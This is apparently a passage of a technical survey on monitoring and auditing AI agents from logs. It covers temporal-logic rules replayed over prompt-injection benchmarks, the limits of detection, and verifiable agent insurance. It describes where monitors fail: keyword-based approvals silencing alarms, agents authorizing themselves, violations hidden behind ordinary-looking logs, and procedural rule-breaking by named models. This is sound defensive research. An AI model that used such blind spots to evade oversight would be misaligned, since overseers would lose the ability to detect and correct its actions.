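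Hu and colleagues study a general version of this, in which a supervisor reads the recorded events and disables others so that faults become diagnosable. Two limits of their supervisors also apply to gateways. A supervisor can block only the events it controls, so a gateway for the file tool is of little use if the agent can also delete files through the shell. It also has to act on what it can observe. If the log records deletions but not approvals, the supervisor cannot distinguish allowed deletions from forbidden ones and would have to block all of them to prevent violations. Finding a suitable supervisor can also take time exponential in the size of the model.

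A gateway that receives approvals can block every deletion that lacks one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) suggests a similar check for email, with the gateway looking for a grant before it delivers a message. If the gateway works, $V$ is empty and there is nothing left to detect. But the reader now depends entirely on the gateway. If a bug lets an unapproved deletion through and the log does not record approvals, the entry looks the same as one for an approved deletion. Someone therefore has to test the gateway and make sure no call can bypass it. This is often easier than modelling the agent, because a gateway is ordinary software with a narrow job.

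The limits on $R$ can also come from known facts about a system. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes a monitor that takes such facts as assumptions, including ones about timing. Its verdicts can be wrong if an assumption is false. In the paper's experiments, the assumptions led to earlier verdicts and let the monitor check rules about unobservable events.

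### Claims about every action

Companies often make claims about all of an agent's actions over some period, such as "a person approved every email the agent sent outside the firm in March". Zhao and colleagues use an invented audit of this claim to illustrate three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undetermined. In their proofs, they assume that the agent and the team that runs it keep a log that may omit actions but never includes one that didn't happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as a mail gateway or an authorization server run by other teams, accurately record what passes through them, and that the agent's team cannot alter those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

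Their same-records lemma adds a third verdict, "undetermined", to the general condition. If two possible histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undetermined" for both. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, $a$ and $b$, each with a valid grant. The agent may have sent only these two, or it may also have sent $c$ without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one happened.

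Three corollaries follow. The one on *coverage* is that a sound rule never returns "supported" when one more violating email could have gone out without changing the independent records. If the claim is false, that verdict would be wrong. If the claim is true, one extra email that has no grant and that the agent leaves out of its log would make it false without changing the records, so a rule that returned "supported" for the true claim would also return it for the false one.

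This result does not hold for a mail gateway's log if every email has to pass through the gateway, because email $c$ would then leave an entry. If the agent can also use webmail in a browser, the corollary applies again.

The corollary on *authorization* is about policies that require a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can return "supported". In the twin history, the agent sends the same email and its own interface logs a confirmation, but nobody approved it. This is possible because the assumptions about the records rule out invented actions but not invented approvals. The two histories can be told apart if the authorization server recorded a grant that names the recipient and the attachment. A grant that only permits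 "sending email" isn't enough, because the person may have had a different recipient in mind. Even the detailed grant doesn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

The corollary on *integrity* concerns logs that vendors advertise as tamper-proof. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain, provided someone outside the team holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. Signatures show who wrote the entries. Neither can support the claim under the conditions of the coverage corollary, because an email that was never logged doesn't change any fingerprint or invalidate any signature. In one experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, a hash chain caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log. A second writer's record of the same actions can fix this, but better cryptography on the same log won't.

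Refuting the claim that an agent had a grant for every email it sent takes much less evidence than supporting it. Zhao and colleagues prove that a single email is enough to contradict the claim if the records establish that the agent sent it and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. Supporting the claim for 10,000 emails requires a grant for each of them and evidence that the agent sent no others.

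The refutation also relies on a complete record, so the difference is smaller than it may appear. If the authorization server has lost an hour of its log, and the grant for an email might have been recorded in that hour, a reader can't determine whether the email violated the policy. Violations that consist of a recorded act are easier to prove. If the policy forbids emails to a certain address, a gateway log entry showing one such email is enough.

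### Which delegation an action belonged to

A log that contains every action may still not show under whose authority the agent acted. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, define a delegation as a lasting permission that a user or service gives to an agent and that the agent can use across many tools. They ask whether an investigator can work out afterwards which actions belonged to which delegation. Logs usually record each event's actor, action, resource, outcome and time. Many also include a trace identifier, which groups calls that led to one another.

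Mishra and Sharad prove that these records do not determine the answer if no field encodes the delegation. With two delegations, the events in any log of at least two events can be divided between them in several ways. The log map discards the division, so each way produces the same log.

Their paper illustrates this with six interleaved events on two traces, but the example contains a slip. It compares a division by trace with a division by tool, and these coincide, because the three events on trace A are also the three events in Google Drive. Dividing the events into reading and writing instead gives a pair that works:

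| Event | Trace | Divided by trace | Divided by type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| 2. Read messages in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 3. Read another file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| 4. Read a page in Confluence | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 5. Post a message in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
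| 6. Write a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |

Suppose delegation 1 permits only reading, while delegation 2 also permits writing. Event 6 is then a violation if the division by trace is correct, but the agent complied if the division by type of action is correct, and the log is consistent with both divisions.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that no field reveals which delegation an event belongs to and that every division of the events is possible. In practice, the circumstances often rule out some divisions. If the user issued delegation 2 only after event 4, the first four events must belong to delegation 1. If an agent finishes one delegation before starting the next, there is no ambiguity. The problem arises when delegations overlap, which Mishra and Sharad expect to be common among agents that work on subtasks in parallel, retry failed steps and start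 other agents.

The missing field is a delegation identifier, which a gateway attaches to each call as it happens. If agents pass work on to other agents, the log also needs a link from each new delegation to the one it came from. A session identifier is a poor substitute because one delegation can span several sessions. The agent should not fill in the identifier itself, because it could then attribute event 6 to whichever delegation permits writing.

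### What an alarm leaves out

Some readers receive only a policy engine's alarms, which record much less than the log. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) asks whether alarms can show that an agent still behaves as it did when the company admitted it to service. The engine checks each action against fixed rules and outputs a signal $g$ that is 1 if the run contains a forbidden action and 0 otherwise. The admitted behavior $A_0$ is a set of runs, and whether a run belongs to it can depend on overall patterns, such as how often the agent uses each tool.

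The signal only separates runs with an alarm from runs without one, so it can identify just four sets of runs: those with an alarm, those without, all runs, and the empty set. Fernandez's theorem states that $A_0$ is not one of these sets if it contains some runs but not all.

That condition is too weak. Suppose the admitted behavior is "never call the delete tool", and the engine raises an alarm whenever the agent calls it. The alarm then perfectly separates runs in $A_0$ from runs outside it. The theorem requires two runs without an alarm, one inside $A_0$ and one outside it. Given such a pair, the theorem follows immediately from the general condition.

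Fernandez compares the first and last 50 steps of a 300-step simulation. Low-risk tools fell from 72% of the agent's calls to 26%, while medium-risk tools rose from 20% to 70%. The engine raised no alarm in either stretch because none of the agent's six tools was on the forbidden list. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem but gives little evidence of how often the rules that companies actually use would miss such drift.

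The theorem applies to someone who has only the alarms. A reader who has the list of tool calls and knows how the agent behaved at the start can easily see the change. Fernandez therefore keeps the full trace and a snapshot of the early behavior, and scores the distance between them.

Keeping the snapshot fixed matters. A rival detector compared the agent with its own recent history, and the detector's score fell from 0.388 to 0.270 within about 40 steps as the new behavior became part of that history. The score based on the snapshot kept its reference point but was slow, crossing the chosen threshold 206 steps after the drift began. A high score shows only that the agent's behavior has changed, and the change is a violation only if the policy forbids it.

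### Workflow graphs without labels

When several agents work together, their log can be a graph, with a node for each action or output and an arrow wherever one fed into another. Zhang and colleagues consider a reader who has only the shape of this graph, without the labels that identify the agents, actions and times. They ask if this reader can tell whether valid evidence backs the agents' claims about their work, and whether each task went to an agent about as capable as the best one available. They prove that the reader can't tell whenever two possible cases have the same shape but different answers.

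Such cases are easy to find. In one of their test tasks, agents draft a result, check it, repair it and submit it. A repair makes earlier certificates obsolete, so a final result with an up-to-date certificate can have the same graph as one with an obsolete certificate.

Labels that include the certificate's version would settle this example. To judge how tasks were assigned, the reader also needs to know which tasks were open, who had each one and what the other agents could do. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second graph, which records tasks and their assignees, and link its entries to the actions and certificates that justify them.

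### Policies that a single run cannot break

A better record of the run would help in all the cases so far, but for some policies even a perfect record of one run is not enough, because the violation is a difference between runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy slots influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free slots are the same but that busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine on its own, but the assistant violated the policy because its offer depended on the interview.

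Formally, two runs together violate the policy if they have the same task and the same permitted information but disclose different things. A single run always complies, because it cannot differ from itself. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any such violation. This holds whatever the monitor records, including the private reasons for the busy slots.

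Comparing runs solves the problem only if the assistant is deterministic. An assistant that picks a free slot at random will also offer different slots in different runs, even if it leaks nothing. The auditor must then determine whether the *probability* of each offer depends on the hidden reason. The auditor can't do this with certainty from any finite number of runs, because a small enough dependence produces almost the same results as none.

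This leaves statistical tests, which can give false positives. When Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling runs, their first analysis found a significant hidden signal. But the model had offered the same slots whatever the hidden reason, and the signal came from a word count that had picked up a difference in phrasing. After correcting this, they found no leaks, which puts the true rate at no more than 3.7% with 95% confidence. Designers can also prevent this violation by having the assistant write its offer from the free and busy times alone.

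### What statistical detectors can still do

Each of these proofs needs only one pair of runs, and that pair may be rare. A detector that makes occasional mistakes could still be very useful on the runs that agents typically produce.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that an incomplete log can be informative about one policy and useless for another. One of their monitors had labeled events but no record of tasks or certificates, so it lacked information needed for an error-free verdict. It still detected unsupported work with an F1 score of 0.81 in simulated runs and 0.95 in runs with a small language model. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.) It scored 0 at detecting poorly assigned tasks. The researchers injected faults at high rates, so the good scores may not carry over to ordinary work.

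How much of a delegation can be reconstructed from a log can also depend on the kind of work the agents do. Mishra and Sharad tried to reconstruct delegations in simulated logs by grouping events with the same trace identifier. In a workload where each delegation happened to produce one connected trace, this recovered all of the events in the median delegation. It recovered 6% when agents ran subtasks in parallel, and 4% when they often retried steps.

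The impossibility results still set a floor on the error rate. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on a certain log with probability $a$. If a compliant run and a violating run both leave this log, the probability of a false alarm on the first is $a$ and the probability of missing the second is $1-a$. The two always add up to 1, so on this pair the detector does no better than a coin toss. Over many runs, what matters is the share $p$ of violations among all the runs that leave the log. The best possible guess is wrong in a fraction

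$$\min(p,\,1-p)$$

of them. If 2% of the deletions behind a given log were unapproved, always answering "compliant" is right 98% of the time and finds no violations. A more capable model reading the same log cannot improve on this accuracy. An additional field can, if it splits these runs into groups with different shares of violations.

When violations are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 deletions were unapproved, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 2% of the approved ones. It will flag 90 violations and 1,998 approved deletions. This greatly helps a reviewer, who has about 2,100 cases to check instead of 100,000. But an alarm alone is weak evidence against any one run, since more than 95% of the flagged deletions were approved.

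The share $p$ for a given log also depends on which agents are running, what they are working on and how they respond to monitoring. If an agent learns to violate policy while leaving ordinary-looking logs, $p$ rises for those logs while the detector continues to pass them. A company can't estimate $p$ from the log alone. It has to find out what happened in at least a sample of runs, for example by asking managers which of 500 deletions they had approved by telephone.

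## Temporal rules replayed over recorded agent runs

Some public benchmarks include recorded runs whose outcomes are already known. AgentDojo, for example, labels each run by whether an attack hidden in the agent's inputs succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues used three such benchmarks to measure how well formal rules about the order of events separate harmful runs from harmless ones. They translated the recorded runs into events and processed them with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, without running any agents or using a language model as a judge.

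### One rule as a formula

The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). It uses the same operators $G$ and $P$ as Bollig's formulas. It also has variables for data such as files or account numbers, which makes it first-order, and time limits on its operators, which make it metric. The rule "no destructive action without an earlier approval" becomes

$$G\,\forall a\,\bigl(\mathit{destructive}(a)\rightarrow P\,\mathit{approved}(a)\bigr).$$

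In words, at every point in the run, if an action $a$ is destructive, someone has already approved it. MonPoly looks for points where this fails, that is, where $\mathit{destructive}(a)\wedge\neg P\,\mathit{approved}(a)$ is true.

The rule refers only to past events, so MonPoly can check each action as soon as it appears. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a related language that can also require a later event, such as a citation after every search. Its checker evaluates such rules only after the run has ended.

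Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of the same form, one for each kind of risky action: destroying something, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. They call the rules generic because none refers to a particular benchmark or tool.

### From a recorded run to an event stream

A script classifies each tool call by looking for certain words in the tool's name. "Delete" and "purge" mark a destructive action, "transfer" a financial one, and "confirm", "approve" or "verify" an approval. The script produces no event for a call whose tool name contains none of the words it looks for.

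STAC, one of the three collections, consists of 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking calls leads up to a harmful last step. Chain 395 has four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two disappear, and MonPoly receives

$$\mathit{approval}(395),\quad \mathit{destructive}(395).$$

It raises no alarm, because the approval comes first. Chain 0 leaves the single event $\mathit{export}(0)$, which does set off an alarm.

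The number in brackets identifies the chain, so one approval covers every risky action that follows it in the same run. The two folders raised the same problem, when an approval for one seemed to cover the deletion of the other. The "approval" in chain 395 is also only a tool call by the agent, and the event doesn't show whether a person answered. MonPoly reported no violation here, but it missed an attack, since every STAC chain ends in a harmful step.

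Sorting calls by name also caused errors. The script's first version counted a call as an approval if the tool's name contained "ack", short for "acknowledge". This matched 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack`, and each one turned off all five rules for the rest of its run. The word "transaction" also matched tools that only list past payments. Fixing both errors raised the share of successful AgentDojo attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrected script agreed with the researchers' hand classification on 47 of 54 tools. With other ways of assigning tools to classes, the rules flagged between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful attacks and between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs.

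### What the five rules caught

The table shows how many runs set off at least one of the five rules.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo row covers runs by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Attackers had planted instructions in 6,680 of these runs, and the attack succeeded in 1,931, which are the runs counted as harmful. Because there are only 123 harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the benign firing rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. Across the 22 models with recorded runs and no added defence, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

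Nearly all of the 136 missed STAC chains end in an action outside the five classes, such as changing a calendar entry or a spam filter. Three other monitors, one of them a formally verified version of MonPoly, flagged the same 347 chains. This makes a programming error in the monitor unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good, because all of them checked the same rule on the same events. STAC also contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms the rule would raise.

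On R-Judge, the rules flagged unsafe records only about 1.4 times as often as safe ones. Most of the unsafe records are unsafe because of their content, such as leaked private information or misinformation.

Kekatos and colleagues also measured when the rules fired. In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 342 it fired at that call, and in 577 it never fired. The early alarms are weaker evidence of early detection than they seem, because an agent under attack is often also doing the user's legitimate task, and the rules fire on many legitimate tasks too.

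### Why the rules only spot risky actions

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so $P\,\mathit{approved}(a)$ is always false and each of the five rules fires at every action of its class. A list of risky words would produce the same alarms, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge.

The alarms mostly reflect the kind of work the agent does. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where payments are part of the job, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In its travel tasks, which seldom involve moving money or sending data, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

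Whether the alarms on harmless runs are false depends on what counts as an approval. If the user has to agree after the agent proposes a payment, then the agent did break the rule in these runs, because nobody agreed to anything after the start, and the alarms are false only as signs of an attack. But a user who writes "pay this invoice" has arguably approved the payment already. To apply that reading, a monitor would have to work out which actions the request covers, and the five rules don't take the request into account. Some of the 29.3% therefore comes from a mismatch between the rules and the benchmark's definition of harm, which a more complete log would not remove.

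### A rule about the payee

A rule that uses more of the recorded data does better. The generic rule fires on both of the banking runs described earlier, the payment to a supplier and the payment to an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues replaced it with a rule that every payee must be known:

$$G\,\forall p\,\bigl(\mathit{transfer}(p)\rightarrow P\,\mathit{known\_payee}(p)\bigr).$$

A payee $p$ is known if its account number appeared earlier in the run in a sender or recipient field. The payment to the supplier therefore passes, but the payment to the attacker sets off an alarm because the attacker's account number appears only in the text of an email. A similar rule for AgentDojo's office tasks flags emails to addresses that have not yet appeared in a directory, calendar or similar record returned during the run.

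The likelihood ratio in the last column is the share of successful attacks flagged divided by the share of harmless runs flagged. These banking figures are lower than those above because each row tests a single rule.

| Tasks and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial action | 79.2% of 576 | 44.0% of 25 | 1.80 |
| Banking: transfer to unknown payee | 70.0% of 576 | 24.0% of 25 | 2.92 |
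| Office: any export | 42.5% of 518 | 15.2% of 46 | 2.79 |
| Office: email to unknown recipient | 39.2% of 518 | 10.9% of 46 | 3.61 |

A likelihood ratio measures how much an alarm should change the odds that a run is an attack. If one banking run in 100 is a successful attack, the probability rises to about 1.8% after an alarm from the generic rule and about 2.9% after an alarm from the payee rule. Even with the payee rule, a reviewer would have to look through about 34 harmless runs for every attack.

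In banking, the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% means 6 alarms instead of 11 among 25 harmless runs. The results for other models suggest that GPT-4o is a favourable case. The benign firing rate fell for 20 of the 22 models and stayed the same for the other two, but the median fall was 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

Kekatos and colleagues also pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the models. Compared with the generic rule, the payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none, a difference they found highly significant. However, the payee rule could not have added any, because it is a narrower version of the generic rule. The size of the reduction, about 11 percentage points, is more informative than the significance test.

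The benefit also shrinks when the other generic rules stay on, because a harmless run that no longer sets off the payment rule may still set off another. With both refined rules, the share of harmless banking and office runs with any alarm fell from 40.8% to 32.4%, while detection fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%. No version of the payee rule can identify a legitimate first payment to a new supplier or a fraudulent payment to an existing one.

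### Where approvals can occur

To find out why approvals were so rare, Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages as well as the tool names. For comparison, they added τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run (mean) | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
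| Runs with an approval before the action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

The "action" in the last row is the harmful step in STAC and the change to the data in τ-bench.

Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, so the user has no later turn in which to approve an action, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools requests approval. An approval field in the log would therefore be empty in every run, and better analysis of the log could not recover approvals that were never given.

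STAC does give the user further turns. A search of tool names found approvals in six chains, and a strict search of the users' words found them in 39. But only three chains had an approval before the harmful step, the only place it could have mattered. The attacks work by reaching that step without going back to the user.

In τ-bench, the approvals are in the conversation. All 1,039 that came before a change to the data answered a message in which the agent had called no tool, so they appear to be replies to proposals. About 89% of the runs contain a change to the data, and roughly 59% of those had a recognizable approval. The other runs with changes may be violations, or the user may have agreed in words that the search missed. The generic rules could use these approvals, but τ-bench has no labeled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure detection on it. They recommend a benchmark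 that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

### What each field adds

Kekatos and colleagues then tested how much each kind of recorded information contributes. They reduced AgentDojo's banking logs to only the type of each action, then added information back in steps.

| Level | Information available | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
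| R1 | Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| R2 | Also a reliable origin for the recipient's details | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| R3 | Also an approval identifier | No approvals in 1,545 runs | No approvals in 1,545 runs |
| R4 | Also times and states | No timestamps | No timestamps |

R2 seems to add nothing to R1 in these runs, which include no attempts to deceive the monitor. An attacker can write content that misleads a check on where a value came from, and tying values to the agent's own lookups removed the weakness that the researchers tested. A benchmark without such attempts can't show whether a check of this kind is sound.

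R3 and R4 could not be tested because the runs lack the data, which led Kekatos and colleagues to propose a schema of twelve fields for future logs. They could therefore test timed rules only on the logs they wrote themselves. The alarm condition for the 24-hour consent rule is

$$\mathit{export}(o)\wedge\neg P_{[0,24]}\,\mathit{consent}(o).$$

Other timed rules limited a device to two operations in six hours and required an authorization no more than eight hours old. MonPoly gave the right verdict on all 1,400 generated runs. Because the same people wrote the rules and the runs, this result shows that the software implements the logic correctly, but not how often real agents break such rules.

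In one real record from R-Judge, an agent gave a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The generic rules missed this because "grant" is not one of their risky words. A more specific rule, which requires prior consent for permanent access, caught the violation and stopped firing when the researchers added a consent event.

All these results come from replays, which show where a rule would have fired but not what would have happened next. An agent whose payment is blocked might ask the user, give up, or look for another way to send the money. The benign firing rate is therefore only a rough measure of how much useful work the rules would prevent.

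### Rules written for a particular task

Rules that fit the task can be much more accurate. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also replayed AgentDojo runs, using rules that block an action if its target came from a tool's output and isn't legitimate for the task. These rules would have cut the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false positives on 0.8% of harmless runs. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task, and a company rarely has such a list when a user makes an open-ended request. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the agent only had to write something in its reply.

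On R-Judge, Xiao and colleagues' rules found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Fixed rules can therefore do much better than the generic rules, which found only 23.6% of the unsafe records. Xiao and colleagues could match patterns in messages and tool results as well as tool names. They also derived their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks, so the rules might do much worse on records from elsewhere.

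Missing rules can cause a monitor to overlook more violations than missing data does. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, their monitor caught 75.1% of them. The most influential fact in its rules was whether the forbidden action had succeeded, but giving the monitor perfect information about this raised the share caught to only 75.4%.

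Temporal rules also work well for detecting procedural violations that a log records directly. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 runs from τ²-bench against 37 policy rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Claude 3.7 broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn in 97% to 99% of the runs where it achieved the right outcome. *Willful Disobedience*, which used language models as judges, found procedural violations in 48 of 58 successful runs by an earlier Claude model.

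A monitor can also watch what a program does to the computer, through its system calls, instead of relying on tool names. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) replayed coding-agent runs against rules about these calls. It flagged all 344 attacks within the monitor's scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. No formal monitor could assess 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because someone has to read the content to judge them.

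### Rules about where data can go

MFOTL cannot express some policies, even if the log contains every relevant fact. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. One of its policies is that a casualty's record may not be anywhere from which open data channels lead to an unauthorized server. If the agent opens a channel from the medical network to such a server, it breaks the policy before the record has moved.

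To check this, a monitor has to find out whether a path exists through a network. Let $E(x,y)$ mean that an open channel leads from server $x$ to server $y$. A path of at most two channels is easy to express:

$$E(x,y)\;\vee\;\exists z\,\bigl(E(x,z)\wedge E(z,y)\bigr).$$

Longer paths need longer formulas, and no single first-order formula covers paths of every length in networks of every size. Temporal operators don't help, because they refer to other moments in the run, not to points further along the network. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues conclude that no fixed MFOTL formula captures the policy for all networks.

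Engineers can work around this restriction in practice. If the servers are known and few, an engineer can list all the possible paths. A list based on the channels open at the start becomes outdated when the agent opens another. A formula that reads the current channels can avoid this, but the engineer must set a maximum number of servers in advance. Logics with recursion can express the policy directly. The researchers left the network to a separate monitor that runs an ordinary shortest-path search.

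Their framework combines this spatial monitor with a temporal one for approvals and deadlines and a semantic one for the meaning of text. In one scenario, the agent requests protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and then sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable on its own, but the amended list's free text mentions ammunition, which a medical flight must not carry. To refuse the crossing, the framework has to combine the aircraft's position, its earlier change of status and the wording of the cargo list.

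In a simulated suite of nine attacks and nine harmless runs, each monitor alone let seven attacks through, and the best pair let three through. When they also refused actions that were only suspected violations, all three together stopped every attack and blocked no harmless run. The framework also made no errors on 400 generated runs in each of two military domains. These results are weak evidence that it would perform as well elsewhere, because the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules and the second domain copied the structure of the first. The semantic monitor was also just a fixed list of words, which an attacker could evade by rephrasing.

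Unlike the replays, one of their experiments shows what can happen after a refusal. A scripted planner that didn't know the rules carried out 400 simulated missions. Without the monitors, it committed a violation in 77% of them and always delivered the casualty's record. With the monitors, it committed none and delivered the record in 85%. In the remaining 60, no permitted facility was within reach. The planner was programmed to try another destination or seek the missing authority after a refusal, so a language model might respond less sensibly.

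The researchers also tried to get around their own monitors. They found three tools that could place a record on a forbidden server without going through the spatial check. The agent could also satisfy the temporal rule by authorizing itself to release a record. They fixed this by recording who issued each authorization and ignoring any that came from the agent.

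## Experiments that give the detector more information

Kekatos and colleagues could not measure what an approval record adds in their field ablation, because the AgentDojo runs they replayed contained no approvals. Two other experiments from 2026 gave a checker information it had lacked. In one, the harness turned permissions and similar events into structured records. In the other, the checker received a model of the organization, with facts about files and people that are not in the agent's conversation.

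### Promises that a program can check

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes a scheme in which the company that runs an agent (the provider) makes promises about the agent's behavior and deposits money to back them. A user who finds a broken promise can claim a fixed sum from the deposit.

Each promise is a predicate $\phi$, a small program that reads the recorded run $T$ and some settings $\theta$:

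$$\phi(T;\theta)\in\{\text{satisfied},\ \text{violated}\}.$$

For the promise "the assistant emails only people on this list", the settings specify the email tool, the recipient field, and the permitted addresses. The same run and settings always produce the same verdict. Other predicates require permission before a destructive call, restrict payments to approved merchants, or cap how often the agent may repeat an action. The scheme excludes promises such as "never send money to people I don't like" because no program can check them.

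To check promises about permission, the harness records each approval along with the session, the action's identifier, the tool and its exact inputs. An approval counts only if it came before the call and all these details match the call's. Permission to send Alice one email doesn't cover a different recipient, an edited message or a second email. This is much stricter than the replayed STAC rules, where one call with "confirm" in its name silenced every alarm for the rest of the run.

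The provider stores the records, which may contain private data, and regularly publishes a hash (a short fingerprint) of them on a blockchain. To make a claim, a user puts down a bond. The provider then has three days to send the records to an independent verifier, who compares them with the published hashes and runs the predicate. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back; otherwise, the bond goes to the provider.

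If the provider sends nothing, or sends records that don't match the hashes, the verifier rules for the user. An auditor would have to call such a case undetermined, but an insurance scheme has to decide who pays, and this one assigns the loss from missing evidence to the party that was supposed to keep it. A payout is therefore not proof that the agent violated anything, as Hua and colleagues point out.

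Before a hash is published, the provider can alter the records behind it. In one test, the provider deleted the record of a forbidden file write before publishing, and the user's claim failed. In a second test, the user held a signed checkpoint, which is a signed hash of the records up to that point. The published records no longer matched it, so the claim succeeded. With signed checkpoints, recording added 0.06 to 0.08 seconds per file write, which is small compared with the average of 3.8 seconds per tool call in the team's office-task runs, including the model's writing time. All of this assumes that the harness records every relevant call truthfully.

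### What structured records add

The first version of the paper applied such promises to runs from three benchmarks. AgentDojo supplied successful attacks. In τ³-bench, a newer version of τ²-bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. In ClawsBench, agents do office work in simulated workplace services. The team tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, on ClawsBench.

| Benchmark and model | Violating runs | Caught by the promises | Catchable with extra records | Harmless runs flagged |
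|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 58.6% (156) | 88.0% (234) | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 57.1% (92) | 82.0% (132) | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 111 | 13.5% (15) | 70.3% (78) | 0 of 53 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 154 | 20.1% (31) | 85.1% (131) | 0 of 10 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 4 | 0% (0) | 75.0% (3) | 2 of 56 |
| All | 696 | 42.2% (294) | 83.0% (578) | 18 of 313 |

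The promises did worst on τ³-bench, mainly because its policies require a customer's confirmation before many changes, and the customer gives it in an ordinary chat message. The 30 promises for this benchmark could use only tool calls and their results. They could detect a second modification of the same order, for example, but not a cancellation that the customer never agreed to.

The fourth column is an estimate. For each run in which the promises had caught nothing, a language model judged whether an extra record would have made a violation checkable, specified the record and wrote tests for the check. People then reviewed its answers. The remaining 17% of violating runs contained only violations that require a judgment about content or intent.

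Fifteen of the 18 false alarms had a similar cause to the misses. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and types her address into the request. The promise checks her address against a list built from structured records, and the email sets off an alarm because the address isn't on the list. The other three false alarms came from unclear policies. For instance, a ClawsBench agent read only the metadata of a file the user had named, then shared the file. One clause of the policy requires reading a document before sharing it, but another permits sharing confidential files identified as safe in the task.

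The labels for τ³-bench and ClawsBench are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Two people and three language models labeled 30 runs from each benchmark. The team used these labels to estimate how reliable each model was, and the three models then labeled the remaining runs by weighted vote. On the initial runs, the models' vote matched the majority of all five labelers in 29 of 30 cases for τ³-bench and all 30 for ClawsBench. But the models had three of the five votes, so whenever all three agreed, they formed the majority. The match is therefore weak evidence that people would have labeled the other runs the same way.

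For a revised version, Hua and colleagues changed the harness to emit structured records. The share of violating runs detected rose from 63.6% to 79.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. The whole gain came from τ³-bench, where the promises caught 164 of 274 violating runs, up from 49. The team carried over the AgentDojo figures unchanged.

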